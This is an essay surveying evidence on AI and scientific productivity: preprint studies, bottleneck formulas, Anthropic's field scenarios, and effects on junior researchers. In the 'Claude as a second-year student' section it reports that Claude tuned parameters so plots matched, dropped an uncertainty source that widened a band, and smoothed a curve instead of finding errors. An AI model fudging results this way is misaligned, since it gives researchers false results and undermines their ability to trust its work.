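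These figures describe the papers themselves, so the objection that AI users were always more productive applies less to them. But selection could still matter. If AI suited a few crowded topics from the start, papers that use it would cover a narrow range even if nobody had changed topic because of it. A decline of 5 percent is also small, and might be acceptable in exchange for a large gain in speed. The fall in engagement is more worrying because it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about attention, and because results that nobody else takes up add little to a field's progress, however quickly they are produced.

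### Language models and the number of preprints

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines chatbots specifically. It compares scientists' output with their own earlier output, which removes the simplest form of selection bias. A scientist who always published a lot counts as a success for AI only if she now publishes even more.

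The team could not see who used a language model, so it used a detector that looks for words more common in AI-written text than in human text. It counted authors as adopters from the month they first posted a flagged abstract, and compared them with similar authors who had no flagged papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, gives the results for 2.1 million preprints from three servers. Adopters' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (mainly the social sciences).

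*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, May 2026) shows that much of such a rise could come from how the team dated AI adoption. Their dating method could produce a rise even if AI had no effect.

Suppose an author posts μ papers a month on average, at random intervals, and the detector flags each paper with probability p. The month before her first flagged paper contains, by definition, only unflagged papers. She writes μ(1 − p) of those in an average month. The months after adoption have no such restriction, so they contain μ papers on average. The analysis takes the month before adoption as its baseline, and her output therefore seems to rise by a factor of

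μ / (μ(1 − p)) = 1 / (1 − p)

If the detector flags one paper in five, the apparent rise is 25 percent, and nothing about the author has changed.

Renault and colleagues then tried the method on real arXiv data with flags that had nothing to do with language models. Their results, converted to percentages, were:

| What marks an author's "adoption" | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| First abstract that the AI detector flags | 43% |
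| First abstract with an ordinary word ("data", "paper" or "find") | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random | 35% |
| First abstract that the detector flags in 2021–2022, before ChatGPT | 12% |

Using the word "data" in an abstract obviously doesn't make a scientist 45 percent more productive.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the distortion exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Random flags tend to land on prolific authors, who are also more likely to be real adopters, so part of the rise in the table may be a true effect. When the team randomly flagged the same share of papers as the detector did, adopters' later output was still 13 to 20 percent higher than random flagging could explain.

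They also tried methods that avoid the distorted baseline. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose 17 percent, or 25 percent for authors with clearer signs of AI use. They found no rise when they applied the same procedure to data from before ChatGPT. But this comparison has no control group, so it includes any general growth in publishing over those two years. A stricter method, which counts future adopters among the controls, gave an increase of only 7 percent.

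Renault and colleagues were right that the original method exaggerates the increase, but the reply makes it hard to believe that there was none. The estimate that holds up is roughly 7 to 25 percent, well below the original figures. AI may not have caused even that increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. A scientist with three half-finished manuscripts has a good reason to try a language model, but she would have posted more papers that year anyway. The data also end in mid-2024, so they provide little evidence about the models that scientists use now.

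*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) follows social and behavioural scientists into 2025 and looks at peer-reviewed articles instead of preprints. It estimates that AI-assisted writing added about 0.46 papers per researcher per year. The average standing of the journals rose by only about 1 percent, but the extra papers did not all go to weak journals, which is some reassurance that AI users are not just producing papers nobody wants. The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, which could inflate the estimate. Scientists who use AI only for code or data analysis leave no trace in the text and are counted in the comparison group, which biases the estimate downward.

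### When more papers become a problem

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, passing 40,000 in September, and that the volunteers who screen them were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

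A rise of 7 to 25 percent in papers per author can't double a server's submissions. Either newer models have raised output by much more than those of 2023 did, or many more people are submitting. The number of papers listed in one field can also grow faster than the number of separate papers, because arXiv lists a paper under several fields if it is relevant to them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) distinguishes between these two counts.

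The number of papers is a poor measure of knowledge, which is why a server has reason to turn some away. A scientist can divide one result into three papers, or publish a routine calculation that she would once have set aside because writing it up took a week. Some of these papers will be useful to somebody, but they all take time to screen and read, and arXiv has not doubled its number of moderators.

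AI has also made bad papers harder to spot. Before language models, elaborate prose was a rough sign of a careful author, and papers written that way were more likely to get into a journal. As Requarth notes, the *Science* study found the opposite among AI-assisted papers, where more complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication. Editors could once learn something about a manuscript from its first page, but now they have to read further. More than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid.

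### The experiment that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which economists thought for about six months gave them a much better answer. The paper described a large American company that had given an AI tool for designing materials to more than 1,000 of its scientists, one group after another in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised the work.

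They later doubted it and alerted the university. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. People still cite the 44 percent figure in discussions of AI and science, though it is not reliable evidence of anything. MIT's decision also doesn't suggest that AI fails to help scientists.

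The paper attracted so much attention because it seemed to combine working scientists, randomly assigned access to AI and a count of discoveries. No reliable study has yet combined all three. The email experiment used random assignment but counted revisions rather than discoveries, and the preprint studies counted papers by people who had chosen to use AI.

OpenAI had a chance to fill part of the gap. It chose the first members of its free programme by lottery, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). The applicants who lost would make an unusually good comparison group, because they wanted the tool just as much and missed out by chance. But in November, OpenAI switched to first come, first served and promised access to eligible researchers on the waiting list. The losers therefore went without free access for only a few months,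 which is too short for most discoveries, and they could have paid for a subscription during that time.

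## How much faster could science as a whole become?

AI speeds up only some of the work in a research project. A biologist who used to spend a week analysing her data may now need an hour, but her cells still take as long to grow. To estimate the gain for the whole project, we need to know how much of the work AI speeds up and how long the rest takes.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes a year. AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The unchanged part takes 1 − f of a year and the faster part takes f/s, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

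1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the same scientists can do 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as much research. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on extra processors. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f). If AI did 38 percent of the work instantly, scientists could do 1.6 times as much research, or 2.1 times as much at 52 percent. For a 16-fold gain, AI would have to do 15/16 of the work instantly, or about 94 percent.

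| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is twice as fast | AI is ten times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 52% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 94% | 1.9 | 6.4 | 16 |

If AI can help with 38 percent of the work, it makes little difference whether it does that part ten times as fast or instantly. Scientists would gain more if AI could help with another tenth of the work. Speed matters much more in the last row, where people have hardly anything left to do.

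Economists call the tasks that resist automation "weak links". Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have used the idea to estimate how much automation will add to the output of the whole economy. According to the blog post *Impact of AI on Science Part 2: Beyond Productivity Debate*, they expect output to be 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would be if automation did not accelerate.

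### Anthropic's three scenarios

In November 2026, Anthropic published estimates for individual fields of science, in a study led by the economists Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff. They used SciNet, a database that divides research into 7,262 tasks and estimates how many hours scientists spend on each. A language model rated the tasks by comparing them in pairs and judging which task in each pair AI could do better. The team also surveyed 528 scientists and classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude to see which tasks people already give it.

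The fullest press account is 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese report. It describes three scenarios:

- AI stays as capable as it is now, but every scientist uses it wherever it helps. The team sorted tasks into five levels, from no use of AI to full automation, and counted these as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the hours. On this basis AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of the hours in a new study, depending on the field, with a median of 38 percent.
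- AI automates 75 percent of all work that isn't physical.
- AI automates all work that isn't physical.

The table shows how many times as much research each field would produce on the same budget.

| Scenario | Computer science | Statistics | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, used everywhere | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.41 (chemistry) |
| 75% of non-physical work | about 8 | about 7 | 2 to 3 |
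| All non-physical work | 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 | 3 to 4 |

The figure of 16 comes from assumptions about prices and speed. The team valued an hour of a researcher's time at $95 and an hour of an AI agent's at $30, and assumed that the agent needs 0.2 hours to do what takes a person one hour. AI then does $95 worth of work for $6, about a sixteenth of the cost. If it did all the work, the same budget would buy about 16 times as much research, and halving the price of AI would double that limit. With s at about 16 and f at 52 percent, the formula gives 1.95, close to the estimates for computer science and statistics in the first scenario.

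Biology and chemistry gain less from AI because someone has to handle the samples. Physical work takes up 38 to 41 percent of research hours in agricultural science, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, but only about 4 percent in most other fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that these estimates assume no automated laboratories. A robot that could purify compounds and maintain cell cultures would let AI direct much of the physical work.

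SciNet's estimates, which have a median of 38 percent, cover only research tasks. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that researchers spend 63 percent of their working time on other work, such as teaching and refereeing. AI would therefore take over 38 percent of the remaining 37 percent, which is 14 percent of the week, or about two thirds of a day. That is close to the 7 hours a week that scientists told Google they already save. 新智元's figure of nearly two days a week is too high because it applies the 38 percent to the whole five-day week.

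The team presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts. Anthropic sells the product in question, and a language model produced most of the key measures. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the team's classifier picked the right field 83 percent of the time and the right task 69 percent of the time. The gains depend more on the ratings of what AI can do, which are harder to test.

As Radar Digital points out, the model also doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials. Suppose these take 40 percent of a laboratory's budget and every extra project needs its share of them. If AI takes over 52 percent of the staff's hours, those hours account for only 31 percent of the budget, so output rises to 1.4 times its original level instead of doubling.

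### Changing the recipe

Some of Anthropic's figures are higher than the bottleneck formula allows. If AI automated 75 percent of the work in computer science, output could rise at most fourfold, but the study gives nearly eightfold. Perhaps the 75 percent is an average over all fields and computer science is above it, but that can't explain the figures for the laboratory sciences. People still do 40 percent of the work there in the last scenario, so the formula allows at most a 2.5-fold rise even if AI is free. The study gives a three- to fourfold rise.

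The likeliest explanation is that the model lets scientists change how they work. The formula assumes a fixed recipe, in which each discovery takes the same amount of bench work as before. But a chemist who used to make 20 compounds to find a good one could simulate thousands and make only the best five. Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI does its share f of the work at a fraction c of the human cost, the gain in a standard model is

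((1 − f) + f × c^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, the recipe is fixed and this is the bottleneck formula with s = 1/c. Take a laboratory science with f = 0.6 and c = 1/16. With σ = 0 the gain is 2.3. With σ = 0.5, it is (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25)⁻², or 3.3, which is within Anthropic's range. (The 0.5 is my choice of example in the sense that any value near it gives a similar answer; nobody has measured σ for chemistry.)

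The size of this effect in practice depends on whether work that needs few resources can replace work that needs many. In materials science it has done so only partly, because chemists still have to make the predicted crystals. A simulation that is often wrong saves them few experiments, however little computing it needs.

### Better choices

The bottleneck formula also assumes that scientists make equally good decisions with and without AI. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in another paper called *AI in Science*, assume instead that AI improves those decisions. They treat research as a search through an enormous number of combinations, and AI as a tool that helps scientists search better but does not fully automate their work.

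The blog post *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* explains a model that divides research into four stages, each with its own productivity: choosing a question, an idea, a design and a test. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) applies the model to drug discovery. Researchers choose which disease target to pursue, then a way of acting on it, and then a molecule from about 10⁶⁰ possible ones. AI is currently best at the design stage, where it has a clear goal and plenty of data.

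In an invented example, a drug project has a 30 percent chance of picking the right target, a 50 percent chance of picking the right mechanism and a 40 percent chance of finding a good molecule. It needs all three to succeed, so its success rate is 6 percent. If AI always found a good molecule, the success rate would rise to 15 percent, the most that improving this step could achieve. If AI instead doubled the chance of picking the right target, the success rate would double to 12 percent, even if choosing the target took only 2 percent of the project's time. Choosing the same target instantly would shorten the project by only 2 percent.

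Better decisions could therefore raise research productivity much more than the formula suggests, but AI is weakest at many of these decisions. Agrawal and colleagues think human judgment remains indispensable for weighing trade-offs, understanding context and reasoning from a surprising observation to an explanation, particularly where data are scarce. They expect AI to help more in biology, which has a lot of data, than in physics, which has few unexplained observations to work from. The rejected machine-learning papers fit this view, because the agents ran experiments competently but chose badly between them.

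Scientists also use AI much less for choosing questions than for other work. In Anthropic's data, generating ideas and hypotheses takes up 7.1 percent of research time but only 4.2 percent of sessions in Claude and 2.1 percent in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The surveyed scientists ranked this activity as the most important for new discoveries.

In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the gain also depends on the share of scientists who are expert in using AI. If AI doubled the experts' output and did nothing for anyone else, a field with 20 percent experts would gain 20 percent, and a field with 80 percent would gain 80 percent. A better AI system would then help little until more scientists had learned to use it.

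### The work that AI creates

AI can also add work at later stages, because somebody has to read, check or test what it produces. If this extra work takes a share d of the original time, the speedup becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + d)

If AI did half the work instantly and created no extra work, output would double. If checking AI's work added a quarter of the original total time, output would rise by only a third, and if checking added half, there would be no gain.

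Human attention has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as employees adopt AI tools and produce more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents, which saves reading time but increases the risk of missing a mistake.

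In the laboratory, the extra work is testing hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues, in their study for Google, found that scientists had a growing backlog of untested ones. For example, a laboratory that could test 20 hypotheses a month, of which 5 percent were right, would make one finding a month. If AI increased the supply to 200 hypotheses a month of the same quality, the laboratory would still make one finding, and 180 hypotheses would join the backlog. But if AI could also rank the 200 so that 15 percent of the top 20 were right, the laboratory would make three findings. The backlog is therefore a sign that testing has become the bottleneck, and AI can still help by improving the choice of what to test.

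Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

We would expect this result if AI sped up the start of a project but left a bottleneck near the end. Six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. The 14 percent increase in projects is surprisingly large, because access raised the share of researchers who used AI for data analysis only from 35 to 42 percent, and the share who used it to check the robustness of their results from 28 to 39 percent. If those additional users started all the extra projects, they must have started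 more than twice as many projects as before. Perhaps existing users began to use AI much more intensively, or chance made the effect look larger than it is.

Many delays in biomedicine have nothing to do with analysis or writing. Blekhman points out that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if the scientist gets it at all, and that recruiting people for a clinical study can take years. AI may lengthen the wait for grants, because if it helps scientists submit twice as many applications, the same number of reviewers will need more time.

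### The pace of AI research

AI research should be one of the easiest fields to speed up. It needs almost no physical work, its researchers adopted AI early, and a computer can score many of the results. But in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

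The bottleneck formula offers one explanation. If writing code took 30 percent of the researchers' time, doing it instantly would make them at most 1.4 times as fast, and less if they had to wait for computers to run their experiments. Another explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded for chips. In that case, AI could be making DeepMind's researchers more productive even though the index continues to rise at the old rate.

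Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because AI may have contributed a large part of the recent gains without raising the total above the trend. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

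Other evidence suggests a faster pace at Anthropic. According to 新智元, METR, which ran the trials with programmers, estimated that Claude had been improving at 1.9 times its earlier rate and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Claude itself. An Anthropic researcher quoted in the same article says that the only bottlenecks now are ideas and computing power, not code. If METR's estimate is right, even the field best suited to AI has roughly doubled its pace at Anthropic but has not clearly sped up at another company.

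### Waiting for patients

The final trial and approval of a drug are a bottleneck that neither code nor computing power can remove. They would take just as long even if AI could design the drug in an afternoon. Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, is meant to treat scarring of the lungs. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the last large test before a company applies for approval, received a dose on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

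A company with enough money can run ten trials at once, but each one still takes just as long. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of new drugs per decade while each patient group still waited years for the one it needs. The wait matters more when each discovery depends on the one before, because researchers can't start the next round until they know how the previous drug performed in people.

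In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to test drugs that barely work. There is a good statistical reason for this. For a trial to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about

16 / d²

patients, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. If AI designs much better drugs, doctors can recruit enough patients far more quickly. But they still have to follow the patients for long enough to see whether the lungs stop scarring, and a small trial can easily miss a rare side effect.

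### Which bottleneck will give way?

Amodei expects AI to ease the shortage of good ideas first, and thinks that sufficiently capable AI will then find ways around many of the other obstacles. For example, more effective drugs would shorten trials, and better measurement would provide more information from each experiment. He therefore expects decades of progress in biology within a few years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming such obstacles. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose forecast already allows for the time that cells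 and trials take. But he expects intelligence to remove much of the delay, while Kapoor and colleagues think people will have to reform the institutions that cause it.

They are equally critical of people who point to clinical trials as the bottleneck and stop there. They ask whether researchers and regulators can make drug testing faster, what prevents companies from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, to argue that a technology can transform society without escaping its ordinary constraints.

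The evidence so far favors Kapoor and colleagues' view over Amodei's for the next few years. Scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, and the social scientists with Claude Code started more projects but didn't submit more papers. Both results are consistent with Amodei's forecast, which applies only once AI is far more capable than the models in these studies.

The two views differ most clearly on what a much better AI would change if grants, trials and regulators stayed as they are. Amodei would expect drugs to begin to show larger effects, and trials to become smaller and shorter under the existing rules. Kapoor and colleagues would expect a longer queue of promising drugs until regulators accepted new kinds of evidence. Regulators are unlikely to trust a simulated trial until they have compared many simulations with results in real patients, and those comparisons will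 take years of ordinary trials.

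## Can AI assistants replace junior researchers?

The head of a laboratory can already choose between hiring a doctoral student and spending the money on AI. Doctoral students, postdocs and research assistants do much of the work that AI is now good at, such as writing code and reproducing published results. Laboratories might hire fewer of them as a result, but cheaper analysis could also lead to more projects that need staff. Even if a laboratory can manage without students, its field may still need them, because they are its only source of future experts.

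### Claude as a second-year student

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, tested whether AI can do a student's work and described the result in *Vibe Physics*, an essay published on Anthropic's website in March 2026. In his department, first-year theory students mostly take classes. Second-year students get a project with an established method and a clear endpoint, so that their supervisor can see where they go wrong. Older students choose their own direction. Schwartz picked a second-year project because he thought the models had already mastered the coursework. He reasoned that if they failed on a problem where he could check every step, they would certainly fail on more open-ended ones.

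The project was about what happens when an electron and a positron collide and debris sprays out. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number between 0 and 1, called the C-parameter. Three particles can't produce a value above 3/4, so the simplest prediction has a sharp edge there, known as the Sudakov shoulder. Close to the edge, the corrections to the prediction grow without limit. Physicists deal with this by resummation, which means adding up the largest part of every correction at once. A familiar series shows why that helps:

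1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … = e^(−x)

At x = 10, the first two terms add up to −9 and the first three to 41, but the whole series adds up to about 0.00005.

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then worked with Claude Opus 4.5 under rules that allowed him to give it only text prompts. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work that GPT and Gemini had done from text prompts. The three models drafted a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude summarized each task as it went so that it could look things up later. After three days, Schwartz had a 20-page draft with plots that agreed with a simulation.

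When he read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. One plot needed a band showing uncertainty from three sources. Claude left out one source because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

The central formula was also wrong. It should have split the prediction into parts that could be calculated separately, including one for the jets of particles and one for the faint radiation around them. Claude had copied a piece from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on that piece. Schwartz missed the problem at first because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to work out what was wrong, but Claude then fixed it after a two-sentence prompt.

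Schwartz also asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's calculations. They caught some errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But in a few places all three models missed terms, so their agreement didn't guarantee that a result was correct. Claude also didn't identify which standard checks to run, though once Schwartz named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes. He thinks a student who had to learn the method first might have needed two weeks.

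The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. He says Claude made his research ten times as fast, which is near the top of the range his estimates imply (about 6 to 11). By his estimates, such a project also takes a supervisor several times as long with a student as alone, so supervisors must have reasons other than speed for giving these projects to students.

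A student does save the supervisor's time, though, and on that measure Claude's advantage is smaller. Suppose a professor spends two hours a week with a student for a year and a half, or about 150 hours. If supervising Claude took two full working weeks, or 80 hours, the paper would appear about 40 times sooner but take about half as much of the professor's time. (The hours are invented.)

Schwartz ranks the models by student year, putting GPT-5 at first-year level in August 2025, because it could do the work for almost any course at Harvard, and Claude Opus 4.5 at second-year level that December. His "blunt extrapolation" is that models would reach the level of a finished doctorate or a postdoc around March 2027, which is roughly what you get by adding one student year every four months. But the steps aren't equal. A third-year student has to choose a problem and sometimes realise that the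 original question was wrong, and Schwartz says the models lack this "taste". Their progress from coursework to a well-defined project is therefore weak evidence of how soon they will acquire it.

### Problems that suit the tool

Schwartz found the first collaboration exhausting, and in the summer of 2026 he began to look for problems that suited Claude better. According to Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, he started by asking Claude to combine methods from several of his papers and related work, write the missing code and reproduce the published results. He might once have given this job to a graduate student. Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about twenty minutes, while his own code had taken him weeks to write. It also told him about a better algorithm he hadn't known.

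The work grew into a toolkit for exact calculations, presented in *BootLoops* (2026). The paper says that none of the methods is new and that its contribution is to collect them in one place where a language model can use them. It contrasts the toolkit, which is for a model under human supervision, with systems such as the AI Scientist, which are meant to work alone.

One of the problems Claude found was in ecology. According to the neutral theory of biodiversity, chance births, deaths and migration alone could explain which tree species make up a forest. Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing the theory in 2005, but it took too much computing to use on a large scale. Schwartz and Claude used BootLoops to apply it to a forest in Panama, and the result indicated that the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

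Schwartz was excited, but James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, told him that the result would probably be "met with a shrug by many ecologists", who already knew, though less precisely, that real forests change faster than chance alone can explain. O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what was left, which could reveal the effects of competition and differences between species. The two then built a model on that basis.

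In this project, AI did technical work that had been out of reach for twenty years, and a senior specialist made it interesting. That is better news for specialists than for students whose main contribution is technical. By October, Schwartz had 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, all still being explored and verified. In his own field, he can judge the results that Claude calls fantastic, and often they aren't. In most of the other 17, he needs a specialist like O'Dwyer to judge them.

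Schwartz has been a visiting researcher at Anthropic, which published both of his accounts. The accounts don't read like advertising, because he lists Claude's failures in detail, but he is one unusually skilled user. Reports from astrophysics are more mixed. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature for *Science*, describes how ChatGPT took a few minutes to solve a data-fitting problem that had held up Alyssa Goodman's group at Harvard for years. Her colleague Cecilia Garraffo asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative to Einstein's theory of gravity, and both "failed miserably". Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper on the problem, but Garraffo found only familiar ideas in complicated language. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* also found that scientists liked many features of Anthropic's research system but thought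 its reasoning needed work.

AI can therefore do most of the technical tasks in an early doctoral project in theoretical science, provided an expert checks its work. The same isn't true of experiments. Schwartz advises students who want a scientific career to consider hands-on fields, which involve tasks such as tightening a flange by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber.

### Will laboratories hire fewer juniors?

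In September 2025, a guest speaker at New York University ran an AI agent called Denario in the background while he talked. As finished papers kept appearing on the screen behind him, he told an audience of mostly graduate students that you no longer need graduate students. Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year doctoral student, told Sokol that the remark annoyed him and that even Denario's best papers didn't look very useful.

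Some supervisors feel the same temptation but are reluctant to act on it. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Sokol that he could turn many of the things he discusses with students into prompts and get results much faster. He had not wanted to say so the day before, when students were in the room. He also said he wasn't sure he wanted to work that way and would rather spend months on a problem with a person than minutes with a chatbot.

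Such remarks show what supervisors are thinking about, but not whom they hire. The closest thing to a large dataset on hiring is the analysis of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues. Zinner reports that, in this analysis, papers that used AI had 31 percent fewer junior authors, about two instead of nearly three. This does not by itself show a loss of jobs. Suppose a laboratory has six juniors who write two papers a year, with three juniors on each. If AI lets them work in pairs, they write three papers a year. The number of juniors per paper falls by a third, but all six still have their jobs.

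Papers that use AI may also come from kinds of research that never needed large teams. Most of the data predate chatbots, so they can't show what happens when a laboratory adopts a workflow like Schwartz's. The same analysis estimated that juniors who used AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner, judging by when they first appeared as last author. AI may not be the reason, because juniors in well-equipped groups are probably more likely both to use AI and to be promoted early.

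Whether AI reduces hiring depends partly on how laboratories use the time it saves. If each project needs half as many junior hours, a laboratory needs half as many juniors to run the same number of projects, but the same number of juniors if it runs twice as many projects. Running twice as many also requires a supervisor with enough attention for them all. Schwartz keeps four or five projects going at once and switches between windows to check the output. A supervisor who works like that has less time for students, even if the laboratory can still pay them.

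The number of junior researchers can also fall because fewer people want to become researchers. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue between the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich, Kontorovich says doctoral students hear from social media, their peers and some famous professors that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they can. He argues that people will still be paid to do mathematics. But if enough students believe the rumour, the field will lose them even if departments cut no places.

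Sokol reports that in the United States, sharp cuts to science funding and threats to foreign students' visas were already putting pressure on astronomy. Ethan Vishniac, who edits the American Astronomical Society's journals, called the situation of young scientists "nightmarish". Because these pressures could also reduce American doctoral admissions, a fall since 2025 is, on its own, weak evidence about AI's effect.

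Comparing fields and countries would give a better estimate of AI's effect. Suppose admissions fell by 20 percent in American theoretical physics and by 15 percent in American experimental physics, while in a country without cuts they fell by 5 percent in theory and not at all in experiment. (These figures are invented.) Since AI can replace far more of the work in theory, the 5-point gap between the fields would be a reasonable estimate of its effect, and the 15-point gap between the countries would be due to the cuts. The estimate would be wrong if the government had cut funding for theory more than for experiment. It would also be hard to interpret if laboratories turned to AI because they had lost the money for a student, since both the cuts and AI would then have contributed to the drop.

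### Alice, Bob and the year of confusion

The best-known argument for still having students learn research by doing the work themselves comes from Minas Karamanis (2026), a cosmology postdoc at Berkeley, in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*. He imagines a new professor with two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that would take the professor a month or two and should take a student a year. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand, gets confused and debugs her own code. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. At weekly meetings they ask similar questions, and at the end of the year each has a sound, publishable paper.

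Alice and Bob have made the same progress this year by every measure that a university uses. But Alice can now follow an unfamiliar paper and notice that a plot is wrong before she checks it. If Bob lost the agent, he would be no more capable than when he started. Karamanis concludes that the student was always the real product of the project, and that the paper was only a means of training her.

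He combines two independent arguments. One comes from David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, who argues that people in astrophysics should always be treated as ends and never only as means. Nobody's life depends on the exact age of the universe, so there is little reason to hurry towards the answer if people lose the experience of finding it. This argument holds only for research without practical uses, since a patient with lung disease would rather have the drug sooner, whoever discovers it. Garraffo doesn't accept the argument even for astronomy. She told Sokol that she loves chasing the truth, and that hiding answers so people can feel they discovered them would be narcissistic.

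The other argument also applies to medicine, perhaps more strongly. Somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes, and people learn to do that by making similar mistakes themselves. Karamanis's evidence is Schwartz's own experiment. Karamanis thinks Schwartz was suspicious of a term containing the logarithm of 3 because he had worked out similar terms by hand for years. If Bob had been in charge, Karamanis says, the paper would have been wrong and nobody involved would have known. The nine-loop challenge fits this argument too, since von Hippel wanted to see AI make progress on something he knew was hard from trying something similar himself.

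Some people expect the next models to stop making these mistakes, but Karamanis thinks better models will only widen the range of problems that a supervised agent can tackle, and that somebody will still have to know what the answer should look like. Events since March count partly against him. Schwartz had to correct Claude through 110 drafts in December 2025, but the nine-loop calculation the following August needed almost no supervision. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that problem had a clearer recipe, but it suggests that the need for constant supervision can shrink quickly. An expert still had to check the result, so Karamanis seems right wherever only an expert can recognise a correct answer, and much less so where a proof checker can.

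It isn't clear how long this will last. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports on a session for early-career physicists at which Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. His evidence was the growing number of adjustable parameters in the models, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disagreed strongly and said that asking good questions was so far entirely a human skill. But both thought AI might learn to ask them within the next decade.

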